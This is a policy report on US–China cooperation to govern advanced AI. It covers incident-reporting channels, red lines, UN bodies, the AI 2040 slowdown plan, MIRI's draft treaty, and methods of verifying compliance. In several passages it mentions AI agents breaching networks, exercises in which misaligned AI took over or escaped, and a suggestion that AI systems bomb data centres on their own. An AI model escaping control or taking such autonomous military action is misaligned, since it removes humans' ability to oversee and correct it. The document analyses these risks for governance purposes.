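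The September texts do not define an incident, so the governments must also agree on a threshold for notification. Triolo suggests that they notify each other when an autonomous agent gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's threshold would produce many more messages, some about trivial break-ins, but it would give the staff practice and catch some incidents before anyone was hurt.

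Those staff need enough technical knowledge to interpret logs at any hour and enough authority to wake a minister. Triolo thinks they could work in existing AI safety institutes or in new regulatory bodies. Melanie Sisson of Brookings adds that an incident affecting nuclear command systems should be reported quickly to both presidents. The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar staffing problem when they agreed in September 1987 to set up round-the-clock Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers. The centers opened the following spring, so a serious version of the AI channel could plausibly take about six months. If the median time until dangerous AI arrives is two years, the channel would have a 0.84 chance of being ready in time.

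Protecting secrets may be the hardest part. Evidence that clears one government of an attack could show the other how a leading model works or which software flaw the agent used. The two sides could agree in advance on a minimum set of facts to share, such as the time of the intrusion, the network addresses involved and the command that stops the agent. They could also promise not to exploit any weakness they learn about, though neither could easily check that the other had kept that promise.

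Governments can stop using a working channel when relations deteriorate. China suspended regular maritime safety talks with the United States after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in August 2022, and they resumed only in April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. A 20-month suspension could outlast the period in which an AI channel would matter most. Routine use might make suspension less likely, since weekly exchanges between operators would be useful to both governments in ordinary times.

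### Red lines and common tests

A red line is a limit on what AI systems may do or on what developers may build. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists, including Bengio, Hinton and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, proposed five at a meeting in Beijing. They said AI should not copy or improve itself without human approval and assistance, seek power improperly, help design weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks autonomously, or deceive its own developers. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people asked governments to agree on international red lines by the end of 2026. The 2024 statement by Biden and Xi on nuclear weapons already states one narrow limit of this kind.

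Red lines are quick to announce, but their wording can hide disagreement. OpenAI openly plans to build an automated AI researcher, and it is unclear whether a red line against AI improving AI "without human approval and help" would cover that system if people approved each new project. A company could say it doesn't, even if its managers approved work they could no longer follow. The line against helping with weapons of mass destruction is clearer, and both governments have good reasons to enforce it at home, because terrorists could threaten either country.

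Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* argues that red lines should come only after gradual confidence-building has restored some trust. It recommends starting with a few narrow risks that both sides can treat as technical problems, separately from export controls. That sequence suits governments that have years to complete it. If automated research arrives in 2027, the two governments may have to negotiate limits while they are still learning to exchange test results.

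The United States and China could still adopt parallel domestic rules despite Trump's opposition to global regulation. Without a treaty or an international regulator, each government could, for example, require its own developers to test whether their models could help someone make biological weapons. The rules could take different forms, which would help because the American system relies largely on voluntary commitments and China's on central direction. Either government could start at once, but it could also stop enforcing its rules without telling the other, so parallel action works best for precautions a government would want even if its rival took none.

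Common tests would make parallel rules easier to compare. Suppose a model can complete a dangerous hacking task on 10% of attempts. The chance that it succeeds at least once in $k$ independent attempts is

$1-(1-0.1)^k$

The probability that the model succeeds at least once is 10% for one attempt, 41% for five and over 99% for 50. Two competent laboratories could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model by allowing different numbers of attempts. They need to agree on that number, as well as the tools the model may use, the computing budget, and how hard testers should try to get around its refusals.

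Government AI safety institutes already do some of this work. In November 2024, institutes from Britain, the United States, Japan, Singapore and other countries formed an international network, which has run joint testing exercises. China did not join at the start. AISI and CAISI's joint tests of Kimi K3 show that two governments can study a Chinese open-weight model without China's help. Testing closed models in both countries would need the companies' cooperation.

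Bessent's proposed exchange could begin with test design, scoring and ways of monitoring models. Governments would have to keep some material to themselves, since a detailed test of whether a model can help make a pathogen may contain useful instructions for making one. Shared tests would help both countries recognise dangerous models, though they would not oblige anyone to withhold a model that failed.

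### Mandatory notification

A channel between Washington and Beijing excludes other countries. According to VOA, Australia says an OpenAI agent breached one of its government health data portals. Australia would not have received a warning through such a channel. The International Health Regulations, the global rules for reporting disease outbreaks, offer a broader model.

Under these regulations, a government has 48 hours to assess an outbreak after learning of it. It considers whether the outbreak has a serious effect on public health, is unusual or unexpected, could spread internationally, or could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If at least two of these four are true, the government must notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours. Each state keeps a contact point that others can reach at any time.

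An AI version could use four conditions: the damage is serious, the system escaped its developer's control, it could affect computers abroad, and another country might mistake the incident for an attack. The Hugging Face break-in would have met the second and third conditions before anyone had measured the damage. A rule like this gives officials less room to argue about what counts as an emergency, though they could still dispute whether each condition was met.

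Mandatory reporting does not guarantee prompt reporting. In December 2019, the World Health Organization learned of the pneumonia outbreak in Wuhan from public sources, not from a formal notification. The regulations allow the organisation to act on unofficial reports and ask a government to verify them, but not to punish a government for failing to report. Governments also fear that reporting an outbreak will bring travel bans. For AI, the equivalent fears would be lawsuits, sanctions and the loss of customers, so states might agree not to penalise a country for an accident it reports promptly.

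International rules for reporting incidents can take years to put in place. The revised International Health Regulations took effect in 2007, four years after the SARS epidemic exposed the weakness of the old ones. Governments moved faster after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, and their convention on early notification of nuclear accidents took effect within six months. The International Atomic Energy Agency already existed to host the talks and receive the notices, but AI has no comparable body. Choosing a body for this role now would remove a step that could otherwise take months after a disaster.

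### The United Nations and China's proposed organisation

The UN General Assembly created two AI bodies in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who summarise research on non-military AI each year without prescribing policy. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance gives states and other participants a place to discuss policy, with meetings planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The United States voted against appointing the panel's members in February 2026, but 117 countries voted in favour, so the panel could start without American consent.

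Neither body can inspect a data centre or stop a training run. The panel could still help governments agree on facts, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change did before the climate convention of 1992. AI can change substantially within months, so the panel might need to publish urgent warnings between its annual reports. It will also have to rely on companies for evidence about their unreleased models.

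China supports a larger role for the UN. In Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), a foreign ministry spokesman calls the UN the main channel for global AI governance and also endorses bilateral talks. In July 2025, China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as the likely headquarters. The Daily Jagran reports that Xi has since proposed an open-source AI community and a shared cloud platform for the BRICS group of emerging economies.

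These proposals respond to many countries' worry that a few foreign companies will control a technology they depend on. An international body could offer these countries shared models and computing power. But an organisation that shares open-weight models would need a way to exclude the most dangerous ones, or it could increase misuse while reducing the concentration of power. It also could not restrain American companies unless the United States agreed to join.

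### The nuclear agency, the physics laboratory and the satellite consortium

People who want an institution with real powers often borrow the design of an existing one. An agency modelled on the IAEA would send neutral inspectors to data centres and report whether states were following agreed rules. The IAEA's governing board can refer violations to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China both have vetoes. An AI agency with the same procedure could expose cheating by either country but could not count on the Council to punish it. Exposure would still be useful, because the other country could respond by no longer following the rules itself.

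CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, is a model for developing technology together. Twelve states signed its convention in 1953 and shared the cost of equipment that few of them could afford alone. The convention forbids military work and requires the laboratory to make its results public. This openness suits research on making AI safer, but publishing the methods behind the most capable models would help every country catch up, including those that ignore safety rules.

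Some proposals therefore keep CERN's shared ownership but drop its openness. In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a secure multinational laboratory called MAGIC, which would be the only place allowed to develop the most advanced AI. This would remove much of the pressure to race, but it would also create a monopoly, so the members would have to prevent its managers or host country from seizing control. The proposal also depends on a ban on such development everywhere else, which is harder to obtain than the laboratory itself.

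Intelsat, the consortium that built the first global system of communications satellites, shows how a joint project can start quickly with unequal partners. It began in 1964 and launched its first satellite the next year. Its interim agreements linked votes to investment, which gave the American member about 61% of the votes. Permanent agreements followed in 1973 and reduced American dominance. Forethought has suggested a similar structure for advanced AI, since the United States might accept partners sooner if it did not have to give up control immediately.

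The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and helped found a rival organisation, Intersputnik, in 1971. An American-led AI consortium could likewise include allies but not China. It would reduce the danger that one government or company controls the most powerful AI, but the Chinese government might see it as much like a better-funded American national project.

### Which tasks need a standing body

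Even under short timelines, much useful cooperation can begin without a new organisation.

| Task | Lightest workable form | When a standing body becomes worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining incidents | Two states | Many countries need the same warning |
| Limiting military uses | Two states, or parallel policies | The limits include inspections |
| Testing models | National institutes with shared methods | States distrust each other's results |
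| Reporting by companies | Parallel national laws | Governments want to pool the reports |
| Inspection | Two states inspect each other | Neither will admit the other's inspectors, or third countries want assurance |
| Settling disputes | A joint commission | Two sides cannot agree on the facts |
| Joint development | A standing body | From the start, to employ staff and hold the chips |
| Sharing benefits | Bilateral promises | Payments must continue through changes of government |

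If every pair of $n$ states needs its own link, they need $n(n-1)/2$ links, so two states need one and ten need 45. A central body could serve ten states with ten links. This is a strong reason to use an international body for worldwide notification, but it hardly justifies delaying a channel between the two countries with the most capable AI.

Neutral staff can also solve a problem of trust, since American and Chinese engineers might learn valuable secrets while inspecting each other's data centres. Inspectors from a third country could report only whether a site complied, though both governments would have to believe that they were competent and that neither side had recruited them. The United States and China could first take disputes to a joint commission like the one the United States and the Soviet Union created in 1972 to discuss compliance with their missile agreements.

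Benefit-sharing depends more on permanence than the other tasks do. A country that gives up its own AI project in 2027 in return for a share of future wealth needs confidence that it will still receive that share in 2040, when those leading AI development may no longer need its help. A bilateral promise from the current president offers little protection. An institution with its own income and legal rights would offer more, if those leading AI development could not abandon it.

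### What other countries can do

Countries other than the two leaders have reasons not to wait for them. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, urged middle powers (influential countries that are not great powers) to act together. On AI, he wanted to avoid a choice between "hegemons and hyperscalers", meaning dominant states and giant cloud companies. Proposals for such a coalition have at least two purposes. Its members could use their combined influence to restrain the leaders, or build advanced AI together so that they depended less on anyone else.

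Amadori and colleagues argue for the first purpose, proposing that middle powers begin with an agreement against superintelligence and use trade measures and growing membership to press the United States and China to join. The countries that supply chip-making machines, memory and materials have particular influence because neither the United States nor China can quickly replace everything they provide. The European Union can also fine providers of general-purpose AI up to 3% of their worldwide turnover, so access to its market is a second source of pressure.

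This influence is hard to use. ASML depends on light sources from San Diego, and Japan, South Korea and Taiwan rely on American military support. Any of them could face heavy retaliation for withholding supplies from American companies. Export restrictions would also affect future chips more than the millions already installed. If a coalition waited until the danger was obvious, the leaders might therefore already have enough hardware to continue without the coalition's supplies.

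Hosting data centres might also give countries influence, but Trump said in November that he would not allow American companies to build them abroad, KJZZ reports. If he carries out that policy, other countries will have fewer sites to inspect or switch off, and less computing power of their own to negotiate with.

A multinational project would give them another option. With pooled compute equal to a tenth of the leader's, its members would, by the earlier estimate, reach the leader's current capability in 2.1 years if algorithmic efficiency tripled annually, or in about seven months if it grew 60-fold annually. They would probably not overtake the leader, but they could test its safety claims independently and avoid relying entirely on foreign AI for defence. However, a capable third project would also be another competitor in the race unless its members had committed to strict limits.

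The main objection is that no such coalition can bind Washington and Beijing. If both decide to race, declarations by others will not stop them, and economic pressure may arrive too late. The coalition's members may also disagree with each other. The Daily Jagran describes India as favouring flexible rules suited to local needs over strict, uniform international ones, which would fit poorly with a ban on superintelligence.

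Smaller countries can still prepare agreements that the leading powers later accept, as Ireland did with the Non-Proliferation Treaty and three Nordic countries did with the Montreal Protocol. Today such countries could draft incident-reporting rules, train inspectors and offer neutral places for talks without permission from Washington or Beijing. But the Irish and Nordic proposals took years to become treaties in force, so under short timelines this preparation will matter mainly if a crisis makes the leading powers suddenly willing to use it.

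## A US–China agreement to slow AI development

The United States and China could slow most of the world's advanced AI development by themselves, and other countries cannot bind them. The leading developers are American, and their closest followers are Chinese. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* gives figures for AI 2040, the AI Futures Project's July 2026 scenario of a verified slowdown, in which the United States has 80% of the world's AI compute before the deal and China has 8%. The two governments also have most of the influence over new chips, even though much of the supply chain is in other countries.

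### What a pause would gain

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues), a draft agreement published by MIRI in November 2025, estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

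The catch-up formula gives a similar result for the joint pause. If all other countries pooled their 12% of the world's compute, they would have about a seventh as much as the United States. They would match the paused American models after 1.7 years if algorithmic efficiency tripled annually, or after eight months if it grew 16-fold. The estimate for an American pause may be too low if Kokotajlo is right that Chinese developers depend heavily on American ideas. Under either pause, a follower that caught up would only be where the leader stopped, and nobody knows how far that is from superintelligence.

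### The AI 2040 proposal

The AI Futures Project calls its scenario a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the two governments delay it to 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, and 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a July interview with Kokotajlo, explain the main steps:

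1. The two governments take joint control of new chips. Few companies design advanced AI chips and few factories make them, so the governments can restrict sales to licensed customers and put inspectors in the factories.
2. They locate existing chips. Most are in data centres too large to hide, and sales records lead to many of the others. The authors expect the governments to find 98.5% of them.
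3. They move the chips to licensed data centres that both sides can audit. AI development stops for about six months in 2029 while they install the monitoring equipment.
4. They set a ceiling on AI capabilities and raise it for both countries at the same time. Existing companies still train and sell the models.
5. Developers publish their training methods and the activity logs of their training data centres. Model weights stay secret, and customers' use of AI stays private.
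6. In the mid-2030s, the governments halt progress at roughly the level of top human experts. Huge numbers of these AI systems work on alignment inside guarded data centres, watched by AI from other companies and countries.
7. Development continues to superintelligence around 2040 if researchers have solved alignment. If they haven't, the halt can continue indefinitely.

Until the halt, most progress comes from adding compute. The governments hold back new algorithms because these would leak to covert projects more easily than compute would. Each country regulates its own companies. Because the research is public, other governments can see what those companies are doing and object. The United States gives up its lead in algorithms but keeps more compute than China.

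Under the agreement, AI development would be slow only compared with an intelligence explosion. The authors expect the economy to grow by about 85% a year by 2032–33, and only 8% of Americans to have paid work a few years later. These numbers are very speculative, but they show how much change the agreement would still allow.

The scenario's deal begins in 2029, which is too late if the AI Futures Project's newer forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is right. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that governments could begin without new technology by sending people to check that the chips were switched off. A crash programme would then need six to 18 months to get transparent data centres working. If the median time until dangerous AI is two years, a measure that takes that long to set up has a 59% to 84% chance of being ready in time. Switching off the chips in the meantime would greatly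 reduce the danger, but it would interrupt AI services that many businesses rely on.

### Why about a decade

The authors don't want a permanent ban, mainly because they expect any agreement between rivals to break down eventually. Alexander points out that the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. The START nuclear treaties lasted for decades, but the last one expired in 2026. If an AI agreement had a 5% chance of collapsing each year, it would have a 60% chance of lasting ten years, a 28% chance of lasting 25 and an 8% chance of lasting 50.

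Cheating would also become easier over time. The authors calculate that a covert project with the missing 1.5% of compute would take more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion. Meanwhile, better chips and algorithms would let smaller clusters train dangerous AI, until inspectors could no longer find them all. Alexander adds that a long delay would leave people exposed to pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers that advanced AI might reduce.

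These arguments do not require a slowdown of exactly ten years. Kokotajlo calls ten a round number close to the best length in the group's modelling. He would extend the slowdown if alignment research went badly or the agreement looked stable, and he might favour a full shutdown if he became convinced that such agreements could last for decades. MIRI's researchers think alignment may take decades, so a slowdown whose length is based on how long agreements are likely to last could end before the research is done.

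### MIRI's draft agreement

MIRI's draft agreement would stop progress towards superintelligence without setting a date for it to resume. It would ban training runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP. Runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. The ban is strict, since training DeepSeek's R1 took about four times as much compute as the upper limit. People could continue to use existing models. The parties could change the thresholds, and might have to lower them because better algorithms would let developers achieve more with the same compute.

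To enforce the thresholds, the parties would locate existing chips, track new ones and monitor how people use them. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. If each chip performs about $10^{15}$ useful operations a second, 16 of them would take a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one. A small laboratory could therefore still run modest experiments, but secretly training a prohibited model would take it a long time.

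The draft would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. Inspectors would interview researchers and rely partly on whistleblowers. The AI 2040 proposal would instead have dangerous techniques published but ban their use. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement warned that researchers could publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. Kokotajlo replied that limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI was safe. Secrecy would keep such an algorithm from terrorists, but another commenter noted that if only the American and Chinese governments knew of it, each could cheat by secretly using it.

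The halt would last until developers could build superintelligence safely. Scher and colleagues present their draft as a way to carry out a public statement from late 2025, in which tens of thousands of people called for a prohibition until there is "broad scientific consensus" on safety and "strong public buy-in". Governments would have to decide which scientists count towards a consensus and how to measure public support in China, where people cannot vote out the government.

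| | AI 2040 proposal | MIRI's draft agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Reach superintelligence slowly | Prevent superintelligence until it is safe |
| Duration | About a decade, or longer if alignment is unsolved | Open-ended, possibly decades |
| Training | Allowed below a ceiling that both countries raise together | Banned above $10^{24}$ FLOP |
| Compute | Grows enormously in licensed data centres | Monitored, with only small clusters exempt |
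| Research | Public, with dangerous techniques banned from use | Banned if it leads towards superintelligence or weakens verification |
| Decisions | National regulators and bargaining between governments | A US–China Executive Council that can add members |
| Other states | Accept the rules in return for benefits | Receive benefits for joining, or face sanctions and possible disruption |

The two plans begin in much the same way, because both require governments to find the chips and put them under supervision. Governments could therefore start before deciding whether they want a slow path to superintelligence or an open-ended halt.

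### Bringing in other countries

A couple of years gives the United States and China enough time to recruit other states. In the AI 2040 proposal, the two consult other countries from the beginning, and most major countries join a "Consortium" within a year or two. Members accept the rules in return for data centres on their territory, access to AI and a share of the wealth it creates. Alexander describes the members as observers who sort of vote but don't really.

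In MIRI's draft, only the United States and China initially sit on the Executive Council, so that they can change the rules quickly. They can add states with significant power or influence over AI. Scher and colleagues expect nearly all countries to join once they understand the risks. The coalition could restrict chip exports and visas for countries that refuse, or impose sanctions on them. As a last resort, it could disrupt a project to build superintelligence.

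That last resort would be much more dangerous to use against a nuclear-armed state such as Russia than against a small country. Persuasion may also be harder than either plan suggests, because a government would give up its own route to advanced AI in return for promises from the two countries most able to break them. Countries that supply essential chip-making equipment could demand a real vote, but others would have less to bargain with. Hosting data centres would strengthen their position, because they could threaten to seize the centres or shut them down.

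### When both countries would keep the agreement

A simple game illustrates the incentives. Suppose a shared future under the agreement is worth 6 to each country, sole control of superintelligence is worth 10, and living under the other's control is worth 2. If either country races, there is a chance $x$ that people lose control of AI, which is worth 0 to both countries. If both race, each is equally likely to win. When $x$ is 10%, the payoffs are as follows, with the American payoff first.

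| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | 6, 6 | 1.8, 9 |
| US races | 9, 1.8 | 5.4, 5.4 |

Each country does better by racing whatever the other does, so a mere promise to hold back would fail. But if both countries believe that $x$ is 50%, racing while the other holds back is worth only 5, and neither wants to break the agreement first. If one expects the other to race, however, racing too is worth 3 and holding back is worth only 1. Each country will therefore hold back only if it is more than two thirds sure that the other will.

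Detection makes it easier to trust the agreement. Suppose there is a chance $d$ that the other country notices a secret race early enough to join on equal terms. Cheating is then worth less than restraint when

$(1-x)(10-4d) < 6$

| Risk of losing control in a race ($x$) | Chance of detection needed ($d$) |
|---|---|
| 10% | More than 83% |
| 20% | More than 63% |
| 30% | More than 36% |
| Over 40% | None |

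How good verification has to be depends on how high the less worried government thinks the risk is. If American leaders put the risk at 50% and Chinese leaders put it at 10%, the Americans need at least an 83% chance of catching Chinese cheating, however worried they are themselves.

A large lead also makes an agreement less attractive to the leader. If the United States has a 90% chance of winning an open race, racing is worth $9.2(1-x)$ to it, so it prefers the agreement only when it thinks $x$ is above about 35%, even with perfect detection. China, with a 10% chance of winning, prefers the agreement at any level of risk. An unequal bargain might satisfy both. If $x$ is 30%, the race is worth 6.4 to the United States and 2 to China, so both would do better with an agreement that gave the United States 7 and China 5. The AI 2040 proposal includes such a concession by letting the United States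 keep more compute.

The greater difficulty may be that both governments expect to win. If each thinks it has a 70% chance, and $x$ is 10%, each values the race at 6.8 and would refuse an equal bargain worth 6. At least one must be overestimating its chances, but talks could fail before either finds out. The game also treats each country as one person, but a president who hoped to control superintelligence personally might race even when the country would be better off holding back.

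### If the agreement collapses

Kokotajlo thinks the most likely failure is that regulators will approve AI they wrongly believe is safe. His next concern is that the agreement will break down. A new president could withdraw, or a war over Taiwan could end the inspections. Tom Davidson of Forethought warns that the AI 2040 proposal could make such a breakdown extremely dangerous, because the world would have spent years accumulating compute.

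In the scenario, compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and roughly another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year without the deal would therefore take about two weeks in 2033 and 14 hours in 2040. A country that broke the agreement could also immediately use every published technique that regulators had banned.

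The proposal addresses this through "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each country could destroy the other's new data centres if the deal failed, returning both to roughly the compute they had before. The chips could require regular codes from the rival country to keep working. Governments could also build the data centres abroad, such as American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, so that each could destroy the other's without bombing its homeland. Kokotajlo says that if Canada or Mongolia refused, other countries might host them for the money and influence.

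Davidson doubts that governments would detect a violation and act within days, or that they would choose to act at all. A country that destroyed its rival's data centres would lose its own, so the fear of retaliation would protect the cheater. By then, the countries would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, or the cheater could quickly rebuild. That could mean destroying most of the physical economy. China would have a further reason to hesitate, because the destruction would reduce its compute from about half of America's to a tenth.

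A threat to destroy a cheater's compute would help even if it were carried out only half the time. In the example with $x$ at 10%, suppose a country caught cheating ends up with 3 if the other country destroys its compute, and 5.4 if the other country joins the race instead. The chance of detection needed to deter cheating is 83% without the punishment, 63% if the punishment happens half the time, and 50% if it is certain.

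Kokotajlo accepts that governments might lose their nerve, but argues that they would do so mainly when they thought the danger was modest, and that several years of safety research would still have made the situation better than today's. His argument assumes that officials can judge the danger correctly within days, yet his greatest fear is that regulators will misjudge it over months.

Davidson also suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb data centres automatically when they detect a violation. That would make the threat more credible but conflict with the understanding Bessent described in November, that AI should not take major military action autonomously. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, warns that vulnerable data centres could tempt a country to seize or destroy them first, or to act on a false alarm.

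Davidson's objection matters more if the danger without a deal is low. If an uncontrolled race is 99% likely to kill everyone, a faster race can hardly make things worse. If that chance is only 10%, perhaps because a shortage of compute would prevent an intelligence explosion, stockpiling compute could create a danger that would not otherwise exist. Davidson still sympathises with the proposal and considers its basic logic sound.

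### Capping compute or dismantling chip production

Davidson instead proposes that countries stop building data centres and chip factories but allow slow progress in software. If the agreement collapsed, they would need time to build the extra compute before they could use it. A staff member at Lightcone, which helped produce the AI 2040 website, thinks a similar plan could gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios.

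Kokotajlo calls this a reasonable variant but gives several reasons for preferring more compute. Governments can't erase knowledge of an algorithm the way they can destroy a data centre. New kinds of AI may also be more likely than larger versions of familiar systems to break existing safety methods. A safe design might need ten times as much compute as an unsafe one, which would be feasible only if the compute existed. Software advances would also leak to covert projects more easily than hardware.

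Davidson is unsure which approach is safer, but he would start by capping compute because a cap is easier to reverse. Governments can permit more data centres later, but people will fiercely resist destroying valuable ones. This seems a good reason to start with a cap, especially if nobody has yet shown that the threat of destruction would work.

A more drastic version would destroy many existing chips and close the factories that make new ones. Because a modern chip factory takes years to build, a government that abandoned the agreement could not immediately resume the race at full speed. But Taiwan and South Korea would have to give up some of their most important industries, safety researchers would lose compute, and people everywhere could lose AI services that MIRI's draft would preserve. A ban on new factories would be easier to negotiate, but existing ones would keep producing chips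 unless the parties also limited their output.

About ten of the AI Futures Project's roughly 100 tabletop exercises have started from an agreement like the one in the AI 2040 proposal. Kokotajlo says these went much better on average than the others. In roughly two of the failures, governments restricted compute without making research transparent. Alignment research made little progress, a new American administration removed the limits, and misaligned AI took over. These were invented scenarios played by a small group, but they illustrate how a cap on compute can gain time without producing the research that the time was meant for.

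### Whether China would want it and keep to it

The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* doubts that China would see any need for the agreement. It puts the American lead in AI at perhaps eight months and notes that China leads in batteries, electricity generation, industrial robots and many other technologies. A government that expects its position to improve has little reason to accept such intrusive inspections. A co-author of the proposal replied that if China did catch up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal. That is true, but it does not guarantee that both governments will want one at the same time.

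Kokotajlo thinks Chinese leaders could change their minds if they began to fear losing control of AI, or if they realised a shortage of compute would keep them behind. He thinks American export controls have probably made agreement less likely, partly because smuggling means China may not know where all its chips are. Even a sincere Chinese government might then be unable to prove it had no covert project. He favours either enforcing the controls properly or repealing them.

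Davidson worries instead that the AI 2040 proposal would help China too much. China would learn American algorithms and greatly narrow the gap in compute, so it would be in a much stronger position to win the race if the agreement collapsed and nobody destroyed any data centres. He fears that a Chinese victory would probably lead to a global dictatorship, though he thinks the plan would reduce the risk of AI takeover by much more than it would increase the risk of such a dictatorship. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that MIRI's draft would also give up the American technological lead.

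### Using the rules against a rival

Governments can use an agreement meant to stop dangerous research to object to research that is merely profitable for a competitor. In the AI 2040 scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI systems that keep learning after their release. American regulators want to ban such systems, Chinese regulators don't, and the two presidents argue until Xi agrees to a ban that covers both countries.

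*Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that governments would want to know how they would settle such disputes before making their economies vulnerable to each other. In the discussion below the essay, its author adds that if China's economy depended less on AI chips than that of the United States, China might deliberately trigger the destruction of everyone's compute to gain an advantage. Kokotajlo replies that destruction would do so much damage that countries would use it only to stop something worse, and would settle ordinary disputes through diplomacy and sanctions. One of the proposal's authors welcomed suggestions for better procedures, but thinks even unstructured bargaining would be better than an unrestricted race.

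A joint commission with technical staff and fixed deadlines would be a useful start, but the two countries would still need a rule for what happens when it cannot agree. If disputed research stayed banned, either country could block the other's progress, and if it stayed legal, the less cautious government would decide for both. If the two countries could agree on a group of independent experts, both might accept a temporary ban that expired unless those experts renewed it.

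### Power over people and lost benefits

The monitoring needed for an agreement could help governments control their own citizens. *Is it Actually a Deal?* says that under the AI 2040 proposal, only 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide could come with a guarantee that companies store no customer data on them. Another 100 million would have a partial guarantee, and up to 100 billion would have none. In a society that ran on AI, officials might be able to inspect almost everything people did with it.

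One author replied that the plan would still work with much more private computing and without its ban on new open-weight models. He argued that surveillance would be worse in an unrestricted race, where there would be fewer leading companies and the public would know less about how they trained their models. A commenter was not persuaded, arguing that any governments able to carry out the plan could also carry it out without its privacy protections. In one of the exercises that began with an agreement, the American president became a dictator and divided the world with Xi.

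Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* treats fears of a "global panopticon" as exaggerated, and repeats a Washington insider's complaint that technology people think only a world dictatorship could enforce ordinary rules. Counting chips does not in itself require anyone to read private conversations. Governments could reduce the danger of surveillance by separating the two tasks in law and letting courts punish officials who combine them. MIRI's limits on research would be harder to confine in this way, because inspectors would need to question people about their ideas.

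Both plans would also delay some benefits of AI. Under MIRI's draft, people could keep using today's AI but might wait decades for medical advances that depended on better systems. The AI 2040 proposal would cause a much shorter delay, since Alexander imagines a cure for cancer by 2035. Someone who doubts such rapid progress would expect fewer benefits from the plan, but would also have less reason to fear an intelligence explosion.

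### Finding the political will

Scher and colleagues say the political will for their agreement does not exist. AI 2040 gives its own proposal, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening, and Kokotajlo still sees a roughly 15% chance of total catastrophe if it does. The talks of autumn 2026 produced an incident channel and a vague promise of "joint guardrails", far short of either plan.

Kokotajlo thinks people who know Washington well are good at judging what is possible now but poor at predicting what will be possible after AI has changed the world. He points out that the Trump administration went from opposing nearly all AI regulation to ordering a halt to one deployment of Claude. In the AI Futures Project's exercises, the United States and China quite often agreed to shut down AI, but usually too late, after a superintelligent system had escaped.

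Under Kokotajlo's idea of regulating American companies first, the United States could start by requiring leading developers to use 80% of their compute to serve customers and only 20% for research and training, instead of roughly half for each. He guesses that this would slow progress by 25–50%. The government could enforce the rule without detailed knowledge of each experiment, and China would have evidence that the United States was willing to limit its own companies. American negotiators could then ask China for a matching limit within weeks, while MIRI's treaty or the full AI 2040 proposal was still under discussion.

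## Checking compliance with an agreement

If China accepted a matching limit on research compute, American officials would want proof that Chinese developers were keeping to it, and Chinese officials would want the same from OpenAI and Anthropic. Depending on its terms, an agreement might require both sides to check where AI chips are, what people use them for, and what research is going on.

Chips are the easiest to check because they are physical objects made in a few factories, and tens of thousands of them in one place need as much electricity as a town. Their use is harder to check, since operators can use a data centre to answer customers' questions one day and train a new model the next without it looking any different from outside. Research is harder still, because a better training algorithm fits in an email and someone may be able to test it on a cluster too small for anyone to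 notice.

In *Verification for International AI Governance* (July 2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify compliance with rules about what data centres compute, but probably could after a few years of serious work. They made deliberately pessimistic assumptions, such as that developers can spread a large training run over many small sites with little loss of efficiency. They were much less hopeful about verifying detailed rules for AI in weapons, partly because few armed forces would let a rival examine their weapons.

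*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between confirming that declared chips are used as their owners claim and ruling out undeclared chips. The second is especially difficult because a country can let inspectors into a declared data centre but has no comparable way to show that it has no others.

The table lists the main methods, starting with those closest to ready. The set-up times are rough judgements based on the sources discussed below and on older treaties.

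| Method | What it can detect | What it exposes | Set-up time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales and factory records | Missing chips, unexplained orders | Customers and quantities | Weeks to months |
| Satellite images and power data | Large undeclared sites | Location and size | Partly in use already |
| Intelligence | Hidden sites, purchases and plans | Whatever the spies find | In use already |
| Inspectors and interviews | Wrong chip counts, false accounts of projects | Site layouts, staff, possibly training methods | About six months |
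| Protected whistleblowers | Secret projects, including research | Whatever the rules let staff report | Months |
| Monitoring devices | Undeclared training in known data centres | Little if the safeguards work, otherwise models and customer data | One to several years |
| Features built into chips | What each chip is running | The same, in more detail | Several years |

### Counting the chips

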